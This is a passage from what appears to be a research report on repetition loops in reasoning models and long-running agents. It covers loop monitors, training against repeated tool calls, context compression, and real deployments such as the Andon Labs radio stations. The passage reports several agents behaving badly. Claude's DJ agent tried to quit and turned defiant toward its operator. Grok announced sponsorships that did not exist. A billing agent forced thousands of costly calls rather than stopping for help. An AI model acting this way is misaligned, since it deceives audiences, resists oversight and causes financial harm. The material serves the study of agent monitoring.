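Here *r* is the average score in normal reasoning. The sum grows when scores are above *r* and shrinks when they are below it, but it never drops below zero, so a long stretch of normal reasoning can't delay a later alarm. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

Suppose *r* is 0.2 and five sentences score 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0. The sums after each sentence are 0, 0.1, 0.8, 1.4 and 2.2. If the alarm requires the sum to be above a threshold of 1 for two sentences in a row, it goes off after the fifth sentence.

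In tests on eight models, the monitor flagged 64% to 76% of statement loops before the repetition began, an average of 37 to 51 sentences ahead, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. When a single sentence above the threshold was enough to trigger a warning, the monitor caught more loops, but the false alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

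Half of the test responses contained loops, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the monitor caught 74% of loops early and raised false alarms on 24% of normal responses. If 50 of every 1,000 responses looped, the monitor would give 37 correct early warnings and 228 false alarms, so only about 14% of its alarms would be right. An alarm might justify a second check that uses little compute, but not stopping the model.

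The method also requires access to hidden states, which companies that sell closed models generally do not provide. A monitor could use the probabilities of the chosen tokens instead, but Ettifouri and colleagues show why one such measure fails. For each token, the measure adds the logarithm of its probability to the entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about that token, and then keeps a running total. If the model samples normally, these terms average zero. In a confident loop, the probability is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0, so the total barely changes. On artificial data, this monitor detected 42% of confident loops and raised false alarms on 63% of healthy text.

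One study built a CUSUM monitor that combines uncertainty with a direct measure of repeated text, and tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 grade-school math problems. With a poorly chosen baseline, the monitor raised an alarm on about 93% of responses. After calibration, about 60% of the responses it flagged were failures, compared with 38% of all responses. Exact loops were rare in this test. In a compressed version of the model, up to 49% of the wrong responses ran out of tokens before finishing, and a check for repeated wording would miss most of these.

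### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, but Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation with size. Separating the two kinds of loops resolves much of the disagreement. In the table above, statement loops become less common with size in both the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Numerical loops show no steady trend in the DeepSeek models but become more common with size in Qwen3, so the Qwen3 totals barely change. Some of that increase could come from larger models correctly writing out more digits.

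The contest problems mostly test the kind of reasoning in which statement loops arise, because every AIME answer is a whole number and solutions seldom need long decimals. The studies also used different settings. The contest results show the clearest effect of model size under greedy decoding without a repetition penalty, whereas Duan and colleagues used a mild penalty on all open models.

A third measurement supports the size effect for contest problems. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined only failed solutions to the 2025 AIME problems and counted those that returned to a line of reasoning the model had already rejected. With greedy decoding, the shares were 83%, 52% and 44% for distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. With nucleus sampling, they were 48%, 38% and 28%. Larger models solve more problems, so their failures should come from harder ones, yet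 a smaller share of those failures contained loops.

Training can affect looping more than model size does. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looped on 15% of LoopBench problems, compared with 62% for the slightly smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 50% for its 32-billion-parameter counterpart.

Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the measurements covers the strongest models of late 2026. Newer work on open models gives mixed results on whether larger models loop less. *LoopGuard* (2026) found that larger models lasted longer before collapsing into repetition when they wrote from long contexts. But *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found tight loops most visibly in its two largest models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters. Smaller models more often produced "soft" loops, in which a numbered list continues but its entries become identical. When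 one of them listed the 88 constellations with its reasoning mode off, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, but the remaining 41 were all Volans, numbered correctly to 88.

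## Agents that repeat actions in benchmarks

In benchmarks, agents often make a tool call, receive an observation they have already seen, and make the same call again. Observations from tools could in principle pull an agent out of a loop. A model reasoning without tools has no such input, because only its own text enters its context once it starts.

### Early findings

*AgentBench* (2023) tested 27 models as agents in eight settings, including a command line, an online shop and a simulated house. Agents most often failed to finish tasks because they ran out of turns. This ended 82.5% of attempts at a puzzle game and 67.9% of attempts to answer questions from a large database of facts. Some of these agents were too slow and others began repeating themselves, but the benchmark did not count the two groups separately.

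In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo had to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. It opened cabinet 1, found a cloth, closed the cabinet and tried to examine cabinet 2 without first going to it. The simulator returned a message that cabinet 1 was closed. The model output an apology, then opened cabinet 1 again and found the same cloth. It opened that cabinet at least five times and never looked on the countertop, where GPT-4 found the soap. The benchmark used greedy decoding and dropped older messages once the history passed 3,500 tokens, and both choices probably made loops more common.

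*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, organizes 1,642 run logs from seven frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which used MAST to study agents that diagnose faults in cloud software, lists step repetition as the largest share, at 15.7%. The 14 shares add up to 100%, so this is a share of failures. The share of runs that contain a repeated step can be much higher, because one run can fail in several ways.

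Training can make an agent repetitive too. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models on tasks that take several turns, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. On some of the simple games, performance improved, then collapsed. In a gambling task, the models' early answers contained varied reasoning about the options, but later ones all used the same fixed phrases. The researchers call this the "Echo Trap". Training rewards reasoning that happened to work, so it appears more often in the next round of practice, until the model has few other examples to learn from.

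Average reward showed the problem late. In one game, the spread of rewards across attempts dropped sharply at training step 40, while performance was close to its best, but the average collapsed only at step 90. Training only on the half of the tasks with the most varied results prevented the collapse in that game. These runs lasted at most five turns, so the study mainly shows repetition across runs, whereas a degenerate loop occurs within a single run.

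### A model that looped more and solved more

In January 2026, Seah and colleagues reported the cybersecurity tests by government AI institutes described earlier. The agents had to find hidden text in deliberately vulnerable computer systems, with ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The two models, which the researchers call Model F and Model E, had loop rates of 12.4% and 28.9% under the three-in-a-row rule.

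When stuck, Model F usually called a tool that ends the task, often soon after it began to repeat itself, while Model E tended to continue. On the harder of the two benchmarks, Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, compared with 19% for Model F. Doubling Model E's token limit to 5 million barely changed its success rate, so a shortage of tokens did not cause its failures.

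Model E looped more often than Model F but also succeeded more often. In one set of runs, it succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on the easier benchmark and 10.5% on the harder one, compared with 56.5% and 8.2% for Model F. A model with a higher loop rate therefore isn't necessarily worse at the task.

Within each model's results, repetition was more common where the agent did badly. A language model that reviewed the logs from the easier benchmark found repetitive actions much more often on the roughly 40 tasks that the agents usually failed. It also found that internet access had failed in almost all of those tasks. An agent that can't download a file it needs can do little except retry, so the test environment may have caused some of the loops.

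When the researchers raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, it made about 142% more distinct tool calls, but its average score fell by 39%.

### How context compression adds to repetition

*DeLoop*, by Chen and colleagues (October 2026), is the most detailed study of repeated actions. They gave Qwen3-8B 300 CodeGym tasks, with greedy decoding and a limit of 30 turns, and counted loops with the exact-repeat rule. When the history passed 4,096 tokens, the software kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and replaced everything in between with a summary. The same model wrote the summary, with instructions to preserve exact values and completed actions.

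The model looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% with compression, while its success rate fell from 31.7% to 25.1%. The average run grew from 12.2 steps to 15.0, but its text stayed at about 24,000 tokens.

Compression had a similar effect on most of the other models. The loop rate rose from 33.3% to 42.9% for Qwen3-14B and from 26.0% to 38.5% for Qwen3-32B, but stayed at about 44% for Llama-3.1-8B. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of runs without compression and 34.3% with it, a 1.6-fold increase. The study's main comparison gives a 2.9-fold increase for this model, but it leaves out runs with compression enabled that were too short to trigger it. Longer runs loop more often anyway, so the 1.6-fold figure is fairer.

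These tests compressed the history far earlier than most working agents do. The Qwen models compressed it at 4,096 tokens and Gemini at 1,400, whereas Codex does so only after using most of a context window of at least 128,000 tokens. A coding agent can therefore take many more steps between compressions. The strongest models of late 2026 may also loop at different rates.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the loss of old records was responsible for the repetition. They reconstructed 300 histories, each ending just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action, and made two versions of each that differed only in whether they included the most recent completed call and its observation. They sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the completed call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing, which is good evidence that losing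 the record causes repetition.

Qwen3-8B responds to whether the record shows that a call was completed, not simply to a mention of the call. At 150 points where the model had looped, the researchers inserted a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it. The model then made the call in 73.9% of samples, about as often as with a history from before it first ran the call. With the record of the completed call present, it did so in 16.5%. At points where checking again was reasonable, the record had a much weaker effect, and the model still repeated the call in 51.7% of samples. It could therefore distinguish, to some extent, pointless repeats from useful ones.

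Keeping the record does not prevent every loop. The model looped in 29.0% of runs even with its full history, and in a quarter of the compressed runs it repeated a call that the context still contained word for word. One summary that included a list of attempted actions had a loop rate of 62.7%, higher than the ordinary summary. Self-reinforcement might explain this, since a list of past calls also gives the model text to copy, but the study did not test this.

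### Recoverable information and lost position

An agent can also repeat itself after its context is compressed, even when it could easily look up what it has forgotten. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* using AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The apps keep their data, so the agent can request the same information again.

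The researchers stopped runs at 590 points where compression had occurred. From each point, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, sometimes with the recent history intact and sometimes with a summary in its place. With the summary, the agent's first action produced an error about 11 more times per 100 continuations. The first action was a repeated call only about 3 more times per 100, but the gap widened at the second action. The agent apparently ran into errors first and then repeated earlier work to recover what it needed.

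Compression also made it harder for the agent to recognize that it had finished. At the final decision of a run, with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, it ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% when it had only the most recent text. Min and colleagues argue that the order of recent actions and results shows an agent where it is in a task, and that a summary can preserve the facts while making that position less clear.

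The researchers also improved the instructions for writing the summary. They generated several summaries at the same point, measured how many errors and repeats followed each one, and had a model revise the instructions to favor the better summaries. With the revised instructions, MiniMax-M3's success rate on 168 test tasks was 77.1%, compared with 71.4% with the best existing method and 85.7% without compression. With the same instructions, Kimi-K2.7-Code's success rate was 84.5%, compared with 82.7% without compression and 46.1% with the instructions from OpenClaw. The wording of a summary can therefore matter much more than the CodeGym results suggest.

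*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) repeated part of this work with GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3. Compression made the agents less likely to succeed on every attempt at a task, but had less effect on whether they succeeded at least once. Most compressions caused only a little extra work, while a few caused most of the serious damage.

### Training an agent on its own loops

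Chen and colleagues use examples from the model's own runs to train it to stop repeating itself, and they don't change the summaries. Their method is also called DeLoop.

Each example pairs a rejected action with a preferred one. The rejected action is a call that the exact-repeat rule flagged. The preferred action is the first later step in the same run that is neither a repeat nor the same call. In the server-counting task described earlier, the rejected action is the repeated search for an unvisited server, and the preferred action is the later call that marks the server as visited. A loop that the agent never leaves produces no pair. The method does not require knowing whether the run succeeded, and 82.6% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B came from runs that failed.

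The model learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization, a standard way to train a model on comparisons. Let *x* be the history before the repeated call, *y*⁺ the preferred action and *y*⁻ the rejected one. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an action, π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant β, set to 0.05, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in π. The bracket measures how much training has favored the preferred action over the rejected one. It starts at zero, where the loss is about 0.69.

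In one training run, the loss fell mainly because the repeated call became much less probable. The average log-probability of the preferred action fell from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the repeated call fell from −40.6 to −132.6. The bracket is therefore −7.1 + 92.0 = 84.9. Multiplying by 0.05 gives about 4.2, which reduces the loss to about 0.01.

The trained model's choices fit this account. The researchers tested it at 250 points where an agent had looped, on tasks the model had not seen in training. Repeated calls fell from 15.6% to 6.0% of its choices, and final answers rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. The share that matched the recorded recovery stayed at about 20%.

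The preferred action matters even though the model rarely copies it. Replacing it with a random earlier action from the same history resulted in a loop rate of 41.9% after training, compared with about 6% for the real pairs of preferred and rejected actions. Training the model to imitate the preferred actions, without showing it the rejected ones, left the loop rate at 37.7%.

The table shows results on CodeGym with compression. Each model trained on pairs from its own runs.

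| Model | Loop rate before and after | Success before and after | Steps before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

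After training, loops became rarer in every model, but success rose clearly only in the three that already solved more than a third of the tasks. The 14B and 32B models recovered most of the roughly nine percentage points of success lost to compression. The other models may have gained little because leaving a loop helps only if the agent has something better to do next. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Qwen3.5-9B gained 5.6 points and is barely larger than the two models that gained little.

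The benefit carried over unevenly to other tasks. The researchers trained another version of Qwen3-8B that also learned from loops in household and command-line tasks. On 830 web research questions, its loop rate was 1.2%, compared with 22.4% for the untrained model, and its accuracy was the same. In AppWorld, the loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but the success rate also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of elementary-school science experiments, the trained agent still looped in 83.5% of runs.

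### Two thirds of the steps made no measurable difference

The Qwen3-8B result is the clearest evidence in these studies that a step count can mislead. The untrained agent took more than three times as many steps as the trained one but solved almost the same share of tasks, so comparing them by activity would make the untrained agent look far more productive.

On the 164 tasks that the trained agent answered within four steps on average, both agents solved 30.1% of runs. The trained agent averaged 2.7 steps and the untrained agent averaged 13.0. The difference in success rate is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, so the extra ten steps may have helped or hurt a little.

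Most of the steps that disappeared were not exact repeats. Chen and colleagues give the share of each kind of step, from which one can work out the number per run:

| Kind of step | Per run before training | Per run after training |
|---|---|---|
| Same call, same observation | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Same call, new observation | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| All other steps | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| Total | 15.0 | 4.7 |

Exact repeats account for 3.6 of the 10.3 steps saved, or about a third. A perfect detector of exact repeats would have flagged a quarter of the untrained agent's steps, but the trained agent used less than a third as many steps. Evidently, many of the untrained agent's other calls also contributed little to the result, even though they weren't exact repeats.

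Part of the saving in steps came from the agent giving up sooner. About three quarters of the untrained agent's runs failed, and ending a run that would fail anyway saves steps without affecting the success rate. Training with a higher learning rate made the agent give up too soon. The loop rate fell to 0.7% and the average run to 1.6 steps, but the success rate also fell, to 19.3%.

Chen and colleagues explain this risk with a short derivation. Suppose that compression leaves the agent unsure which actions it has already taken, so that each new action has a probability of at least δ of being a repeat. If the agent takes *W* such actions in an average run, it makes at least δ*W* repeats. To keep the average number of repeats at or below ε, it must therefore satisfy

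W ≤ ε / δ

If δ is 0.2 and the target is 0.5 repeats per run, the agent can take at most 2.5 actions after compression. It can take more only if it gets better at recognizing what it has already done. A developer who rewards only a low loop rate may get an agent that hardly acts, which is why the study reports steps and success alongside loops.

### Whether loops cause failure

Runs with loops failed more often for all six models that Chen and colleagues compared. On average, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. The rates were 85% and 68% for Qwen3-8B, and 48% and 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

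Loops could cause these failures by using up the agent's limited turns. But hard tasks could also cause both loops and failures, and they tend to produce longer runs, which have more chances to contain a repeat. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* offers some support for this second explanation. In its tests of Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Confirming an incorrect result was much more closely associated with failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

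The training results allow a rough test. If loops were the only reason for the gap in failure rates, removing them should raise success by

expected gain = (failure rate with loops − failure rate without loops) × drop in loop rate

For Qwen3-8B, this gives a gain of 8.8 points (17.2% × 51.2), but the actual gain was 0.8 points. For Qwen3-14B, it gives 7.1 points (23.1% × 30.6), close to the actual gain of 7.2. Loops therefore seem to be mostly a symptom of failure in the smaller model and a cause of it in the larger one.

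But another experiment weakens the case for the larger model. When Qwen3-14B trained on 8,000 pairs from the 8B model's runs, its loop rate fell to 9.3%, lower than with its own pairs. Its success rate was 44.3%, slightly below the 45.1% it had without training. Fewer loops were evidently not enough to produce the gain it made with its own pairs, so those pairs may have taught it something else. Each of these success rates has a standard error of about three percentage points, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

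The 8B model's success rate could rise without a real drop in its loop rate. Training only on loops from other benchmarks left its CodeGym loop rate at 55.3% but raised success from 25.1% to 31.3%. Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased the loop rate to 63.3%, and success was 29.3%. These differences are small and come from single evaluations, but they are consistent with the prediction's failure for that model.

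The researchers also tried to stop repeated calls directly with the filter mentioned earlier, a duplicate blocker that refused to run a call the agent had already made and returned the earlier result with a warning. The success rate was 25.3%, almost the same as without the blocker, and the average run still took 14.7 steps. The agent proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. It also used slightly more tokens, because it still had to write each call before the blocker could refuse it.

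This shows that running the repeated calls did not cause the agent to fail. Being stuck may still be harmful, because the agent spent its turns on refused calls instead of trying something else. Combining the blocker with the trained model gave a success rate of 27.7%, so the two remedies at least did not interfere with each other.

Ending a run as soon as a detector flagged the agent as stuck saved about two steps per task, but success fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. That difference is only slightly larger than the standard error of about 2.5 points. Still, the preference pairs from successful runs show that agents sometimes leave a loop and solve the task, so an operator who halts every looping agent will lose those runs.

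## Repetitive output in deployments lasting days to months

The benchmark agents had a limit on turns or tokens, and a program scored each run when it ended. A deployed agent may run for months without a limit or a score. The radio experiment mentioned at the start of this report shows what repetition can look like over months. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, started the experiment in December 2025 and published its account in May 2026.

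### Four stations with the same prompt

Andon Labs gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok an internet radio station each, with the same instructions. Each agent could buy songs, plan a schedule, fill the broadcast queue, search the web, post on X, manage its money and check audience statistics. Gizmodo's *An Experiment Put LLMs in Charge of Radio Stations* quotes the prompt, which told each agent to develop a radio personality and turn a profit, and added, "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever." The task had no end point, unlike program repair, where an agent can stop when the tests pass.

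Andon Labs replaced models during the experiment, so it's easy to attribute a behavior to the wrong one. Gizmodo's list includes Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7, but both took over late. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, ran the Claude station until April, and Grok 4.3 arrived only in May. The Decoder attributes Gemini's early broadcasts to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Andon Labs' table lists Gemini 3 Pro, followed by Gemini 3 Flash.

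### Gemini's catchphrase

Andon Labs thought Gemini was the best DJ of the four at first, with a warm and natural style. After 96 hours, it began to pair historical disasters with songs. It introduced Pitbull's "Timber" with an account of a cyclone that killed an estimated 500,000 people in East Pakistan. These pairings were in terrible taste, but each used a new disaster.

Corporate jargon then came to dominate the broadcasts. The agent went from saying "Stay in the manifest" 80 times a day to 229 times, or about once every six minutes. According to The Decoder, the phrase appeared in 99% of broadcasts for 84 days in a row. Every segment followed the same template, with eight program names that changed with the time of day. Andon Labs called the result "unbearable to listen to".

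The details that filled the template were mostly program names, which could be derived from the time of day. By Andon Labs' count, the agent named one real-world entity in roughly 4,461 broadcasts. Although the segments were not identical, a listener would have learned almost nothing more in a week than in an hour, so this fits the definition of a degenerate loop.

The agent could have used web search to bring in new material, but it ran about 190 searches a day for its own vocabulary. These would look like research on a dashboard, but an agent that searches for its own jargon is unlikely to find much that would change its next segment.

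### Grok's weather report

Grok had trouble separating its reasoning from its on-air speech. Mathematical markup leaked into its broadcasts, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "post". It also announced nonexistent sponsorship deals with "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors".

Later, Grok gave the same weather report every three minutes, for 84 days according to The Decoder. That rate comes to 480 reports a day, or about 40,000 over the whole period. The daily total matches Andon Labs' figure of almost 500 broadcasts with the same phrases. Listeners expect weather reports to reuse wording from day to day but to change with the weather.

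When a newer Grok model replaced the old one, it inherited a history full of the old phrases, and self-reinforcement would make it more likely to repeat them. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, a stronger model that took over a repetitive chain of reasoning also looped. Andon Labs did not run the new model with an empty history, so the radio experiment can't show how much the inherited history mattered.

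Grok 4.3, by contrast, generated 5,404 messages, but only about 3% of them, or roughly 160, contained spoken text. The station mostly played music. When the model did speak, Andon Labs thought it sounded more human than before. A message count would not have shown this change either, because it counts messages with and without speech equally.

### Two stations that did not get stuck on a phrase

GPT had the same open-ended task but did not end up repeating a catchphrase. It wrote slow prose that resembled short stories and mentioned the producers and release years of the songs it played. Andon Labs measured vocabulary diversity as the number of different words divided by the total word count. GPT scored 35%, well above the other stations. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it is a fair comparison only between samples of similar length.

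GPT also rarely mentioned real political entities, averaging 1.3 mentions a day and never exceeding 11, while each of the other stations passed 100 on several days. Some of its variety therefore came from description and storytelling, with little from the news. An agent evidently doesn't need a constant supply of current events to avoid repeating itself.

Claude's main problem was closer to goal drift. After an immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, Claude named her on air, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its money on protest songs. It then talked about unions and strikes, and later about its own working conditions. In a long broadcast on March 4, it told listeners that the system was "designed to keep me performing" and tried to quit.

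Andon Labs responded with automated messages of encouragement to keep the station on the air. These could not correct what the agent said, and the agent treated them as orders from an authority and became defiant. The station has apparently been more stable since Opus 4.7 took over in April.

### The dashboard and the transcripts

An operator watching only the volume of activity would have had little reason to step in at any of the four stations. The middle column of this table shows what such an operator would have seen, as reconstructed from the published figures.

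| Station | On a volume dashboard | In the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Segments all day, about 190 searches a day | One template, with "Stay in the manifest" up to 229 times a day |
| Grok, earlier models | Almost 500 broadcasts a day | The same phrases, including an unchanged weather report |
| Grok 4.3 | 5,404 messages | About 160 messages with spoken text |
| GPT | Segments all day | Varied prose about the music |
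| Claude | Segments all day, song purchases until the money ran out | A growing preoccupation with protest, then attempts to quit |

Symphony's five-minute check for inactive agents would never have flagged the Grok station, because the weather report came every three minutes. Of the episodes here, such a check might have caught only Claude's attempt to quit, and only if the agent had gone silent.

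Someone reading the Gemini or Grok transcripts would have noticed the problem within an hour, but might not have learned which station was doing best at its assigned goal, which included making a profit. Gemini was the only agent to close a sponsorship deal in the first phase, worth $45 for a month of advertising, even though GPT had the most varied vocabulary.

### What one run per model can support

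Each model ran only one station, so the experiment can't show that GPT models generally loop less than Gemini or Grok models. Small early differences may have grown as each agent's output became part of its own history. Andon Labs says Claude's fixation on the Minneapolis shooting was "probably arbitrary" and that different news would have led it to another cause. Gemini's catchphrase may have been just as arbitrary.

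Model changes also make it hard to find causes within a single station. When Claude's broadcasts became steadier in April, the agent was running on a new model, but it also had a longer history and different news to discuss.

Andon Labs partly blames the stations' poor business results on the simple program around the agents. It has since moved them to the more capable software that runs its AI-operated store and café. Better memory handling might have prevented some of the repetition, since the wording of a summary strongly affected the agents that Min and colleagues tested. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can repeat itself for months while its activity looks healthy, but not how often this happens.

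### Fast loops and steady loops

Other loops are noticed because of their cost. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security firm, first reported one such case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and it reached the trade press in September. Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) covered the report, and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retold the incident in detail.

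A financial company used an agent to investigate discrepancies in its accounts and let it read and change the billing databases. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value in a record, its formatting tool failed. The agent repeatedly tried to force a correction instead of stopping or asking a person for help. Although nobody had attacked it, it made more than 15,000 calls to expensive outside services in less than an hour, spent about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

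That is at least 250 calls a minute, at a little over $3 each. At the pace of Grok's weather report, 15,000 repetitions would take about a month. Both agents repeated themselves without making progress, but they differ in whether the loop changed the rate of activity:

- In a fast loop, the agent acts far more often than usual, so its spending jumps.
- In a steady loop, the agent keeps to its normal pace, and only the content of its work stops changing.

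Suppose a cost alarm like the one CNCF recommends went off at five times the accounting agent's recent average of $20 an hour. The agent would pass $100 after about 30 calls, or seven seconds into the loop. But in a steady loop, current spending stays at about the average, so no threshold above the average will catch it. After a few weeks, the average consists entirely of spending from the loop.

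A loop whose cost grows slowly can also avoid setting off this alarm. If an agent's daily cost doubles every 30 days, each day costs only about 1.1 times the average of the previous seven. After 84 days, the daily cost is seven times the starting cost, but an alarm set at double the recent average has never gone off. Comparing spending with a fixed baseline from the agent's first week would catch this growth, but not a loop whose cost stays level.

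Churchill argues that an alarm can come too late even for a fast loop, because spending is reported only after the money is gone. If billing data took an hour to reach the alarm in the example above, the agent would already have spent the full $50,000. Churchill instead recommends checking each paid action against a budget and a call-rate limit beforehand, and halting the agent if the action would exceed either. The agent should also stop and call a person when it meets an error it can't resolve.

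These controls suit the accounting agent well but would help much less with the radio stations. A limit strict enough to block one message every three minutes would also stop a good DJ from speaking between songs. A total budget would apply equally to a varied broadcast and a repetitive one. Grok also met no error that could have triggered a stop, since each weather report went out successfully.

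The steady loop may do less financial damage per hour, but it can last far longer. The waste from any loop is

waste = actions per hour × cost per action × hours until someone notices

For the accounting agent, the first two factors were large and the last was less than one hour. Grok broadcast its weather report only 20 times an hour, but over 84 days the repetitions added up to more than two and a half times the number of calls the accounting agent made. If each broadcast had cost five cents, the total would have been about $2,000, but the daily bill would have been only $24, too little to stand out.

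### Whether outside input prevents repetition

The stations may have become repetitive partly because they had almost no listeners. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with ChatGPT's help, summarizes a July 7 follow-up by Andon Labs, which reported that the agents had broadcast to almost no one for months and often drifted into repetitive patterns. After the public launch on May 14, thousands of people tuned in, and Andon Labs added a telephone line so listeners could call the DJs.

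From the launch to July, the stations drew about 27,600 hours of listening and earned about $5,700. Claude's station had the most listeners and 41% of the listening time, and it often acknowledged listeners individually. GPT engaged with its audience less and came third. The station that had been the least repetitive before the launch was therefore not the most popular afterward, although the models and software had changed by then.

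Those changes also prevent a clean test of the audience's effect, because Grok received a new model in the same month that listeners arrived. GPT had already avoided a catchphrase without an audience, so silence from listeners can't be enough to cause a loop. It could still make one more likely in an agent prone to repetition.

An audience doesn't reliably end repetition either. One listener paid Grok a dollar, and the agent treated the listener as a major sponsor, mentioning them 131 times. The payment was new outside information, and the agent turned it into another phrase to repeat. According to Shimabukuro, Grok's broadcasts later deteriorated so badly that Andon Labs paused the station.

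Who chooses the input probably affects how much an agent repeats itself. Fu and colleagues found far less repetition in translation, where the model has to follow a source text, than in free writing. Gemini chose its own search terms, so its narrow vocabulary led to narrow queries. Developers could test this by running two copies of an agent with the same model and starting history, giving one a fixed stream of new material and letting the other do its own searches.

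In OpenLife, a long simulation, agents' outputs grew more distinct from one another over time. This doesn't rule out a loop in every agent, because the stations in the radio experiment also diverged, with Gemini's jargon, Claude's protest songs and Grok's weather report all easy to tell apart. If one agent says only "manifest" and another says only "sunny", their outputs have nothing in common, yet both agents are stuck. An operator looking for loops therefore has to compare each agent with its own past.

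## Measuring repetition in an agent's log

An operator can compare an agent with its own past by calculating how much of the recent text in its log is new. There are several ways to measure this, and each misses some kinds of loops. Run A and Run B, the two agents sorting a backlog of issues, are a convenient test because their activity counts were the same. Run A worked on 400 different issues, while Run B worked on 40 and then repeated that cycle nine times. If each step adds about 2,000 bytes to the log, one cycle of Run B takes up 80,000 bytes and each complete log 800,000.

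### Repeated word sequences

Distinct-n measures the variety of a text by counting its n-grams:

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

Distinct-n equals one minus seq-rep-n, the repetition score that Welleck and colleagues used. If no 4-gram recurs within a cycle, Run B's log has 20,000 different 4-grams out of about 200,000, so its distinct-4 is 0.10. Run A's distinct-4 would be 1 if its comments shared no phrases. Real comments share stock phrases, which lowers both scores, but Run B's would still be far below Run A's.

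This measure also catches some loops in which an agent keeps refilling a template. Suppose an agent posts a 30-word status report every hour and changes only a one-word module name. Each new report adds only the four 4-grams that contain the name, so 100 reports have a distinct-4 of about 0.14. The rule that looks for a repeated 30-gram would miss these reports. However, a weather bulletin with one changing number would score just as low, and an agent that reworded its empty report every hour would score high.

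As with vocabulary diversity, an operator should compare stretches of equal length. Each stretch must also be longer than the cycle. Run B repeats nothing within any 20 steps, so it scores as well as Run A over a stretch that short.

### Compression

Compression software makes a file smaller partly by replacing repeated passages with short references to earlier copies. The compression ratio, which is the original size divided by the compressed size, therefore rises with repetition. But the ratio also depends on how far back the software searches for repeats.

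The compression program gzip looks back only 32,768 bytes. In Run B, the previous copy of each step is 80,000 bytes back, so gzip misses the repetition. If ordinary log text shrinks to a quarter of its size, gzip reduces both logs to about 200,000 bytes. Another program, xz, looks back eight megabytes by default and reduces Run B to a little over 20,000 bytes, a ratio of nearly 40, while Run A's ratio stays near 4. An operator who tried only gzip would conclude that the two runs were equally varied.

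A ratio for the whole log also reacts slowly, since a day of looping hardly changes the figure after a month of good work. It is more useful to calculate how much each new step adds to the compressed size:

new material in a step = C(log with the step) − C(log without it)

where C is the size after compression. With xz, each of Run B's first 40 steps adds about 500 bytes, and each later one adds almost nothing. This is a practical stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity.

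Compression still detects repetition when log entries differ slightly. If each step contains a new timestamp, the software stores the timestamp and replaces the repeated text around it with references to earlier copies. But it can't detect paraphrases, and it treats random identifiers as new material. Healthy logs often compress well too, because every entry repeats the same field names. A sensible threshold therefore has to be based on the agent's own earlier logs.

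### Matching steps despite timestamps

If the issue tracker gives the same reply on each visit, Chen and colleagues' exact-repeat rule marks 360 of Run B's 400 steps. A rule that requires four identical steps in a row marks no steps.

A single changing field is enough to defeat exact matching. Suppose the tracker returns this observation for issue 17:

`issue 17, open, fetched 09:14:02, request 8f3a`

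One cycle later, it returns:

`issue 17, open, fetched 09:52:40, request c71d`

The two observations differ, so the rule no longer sees a repeat. If this happens at every step, the number of flagged steps drops from 360 to zero. The remedy is to canonicalize the observations as well as the calls, replacing times and request numbers with placeholders before comparing them. Both replies then become:

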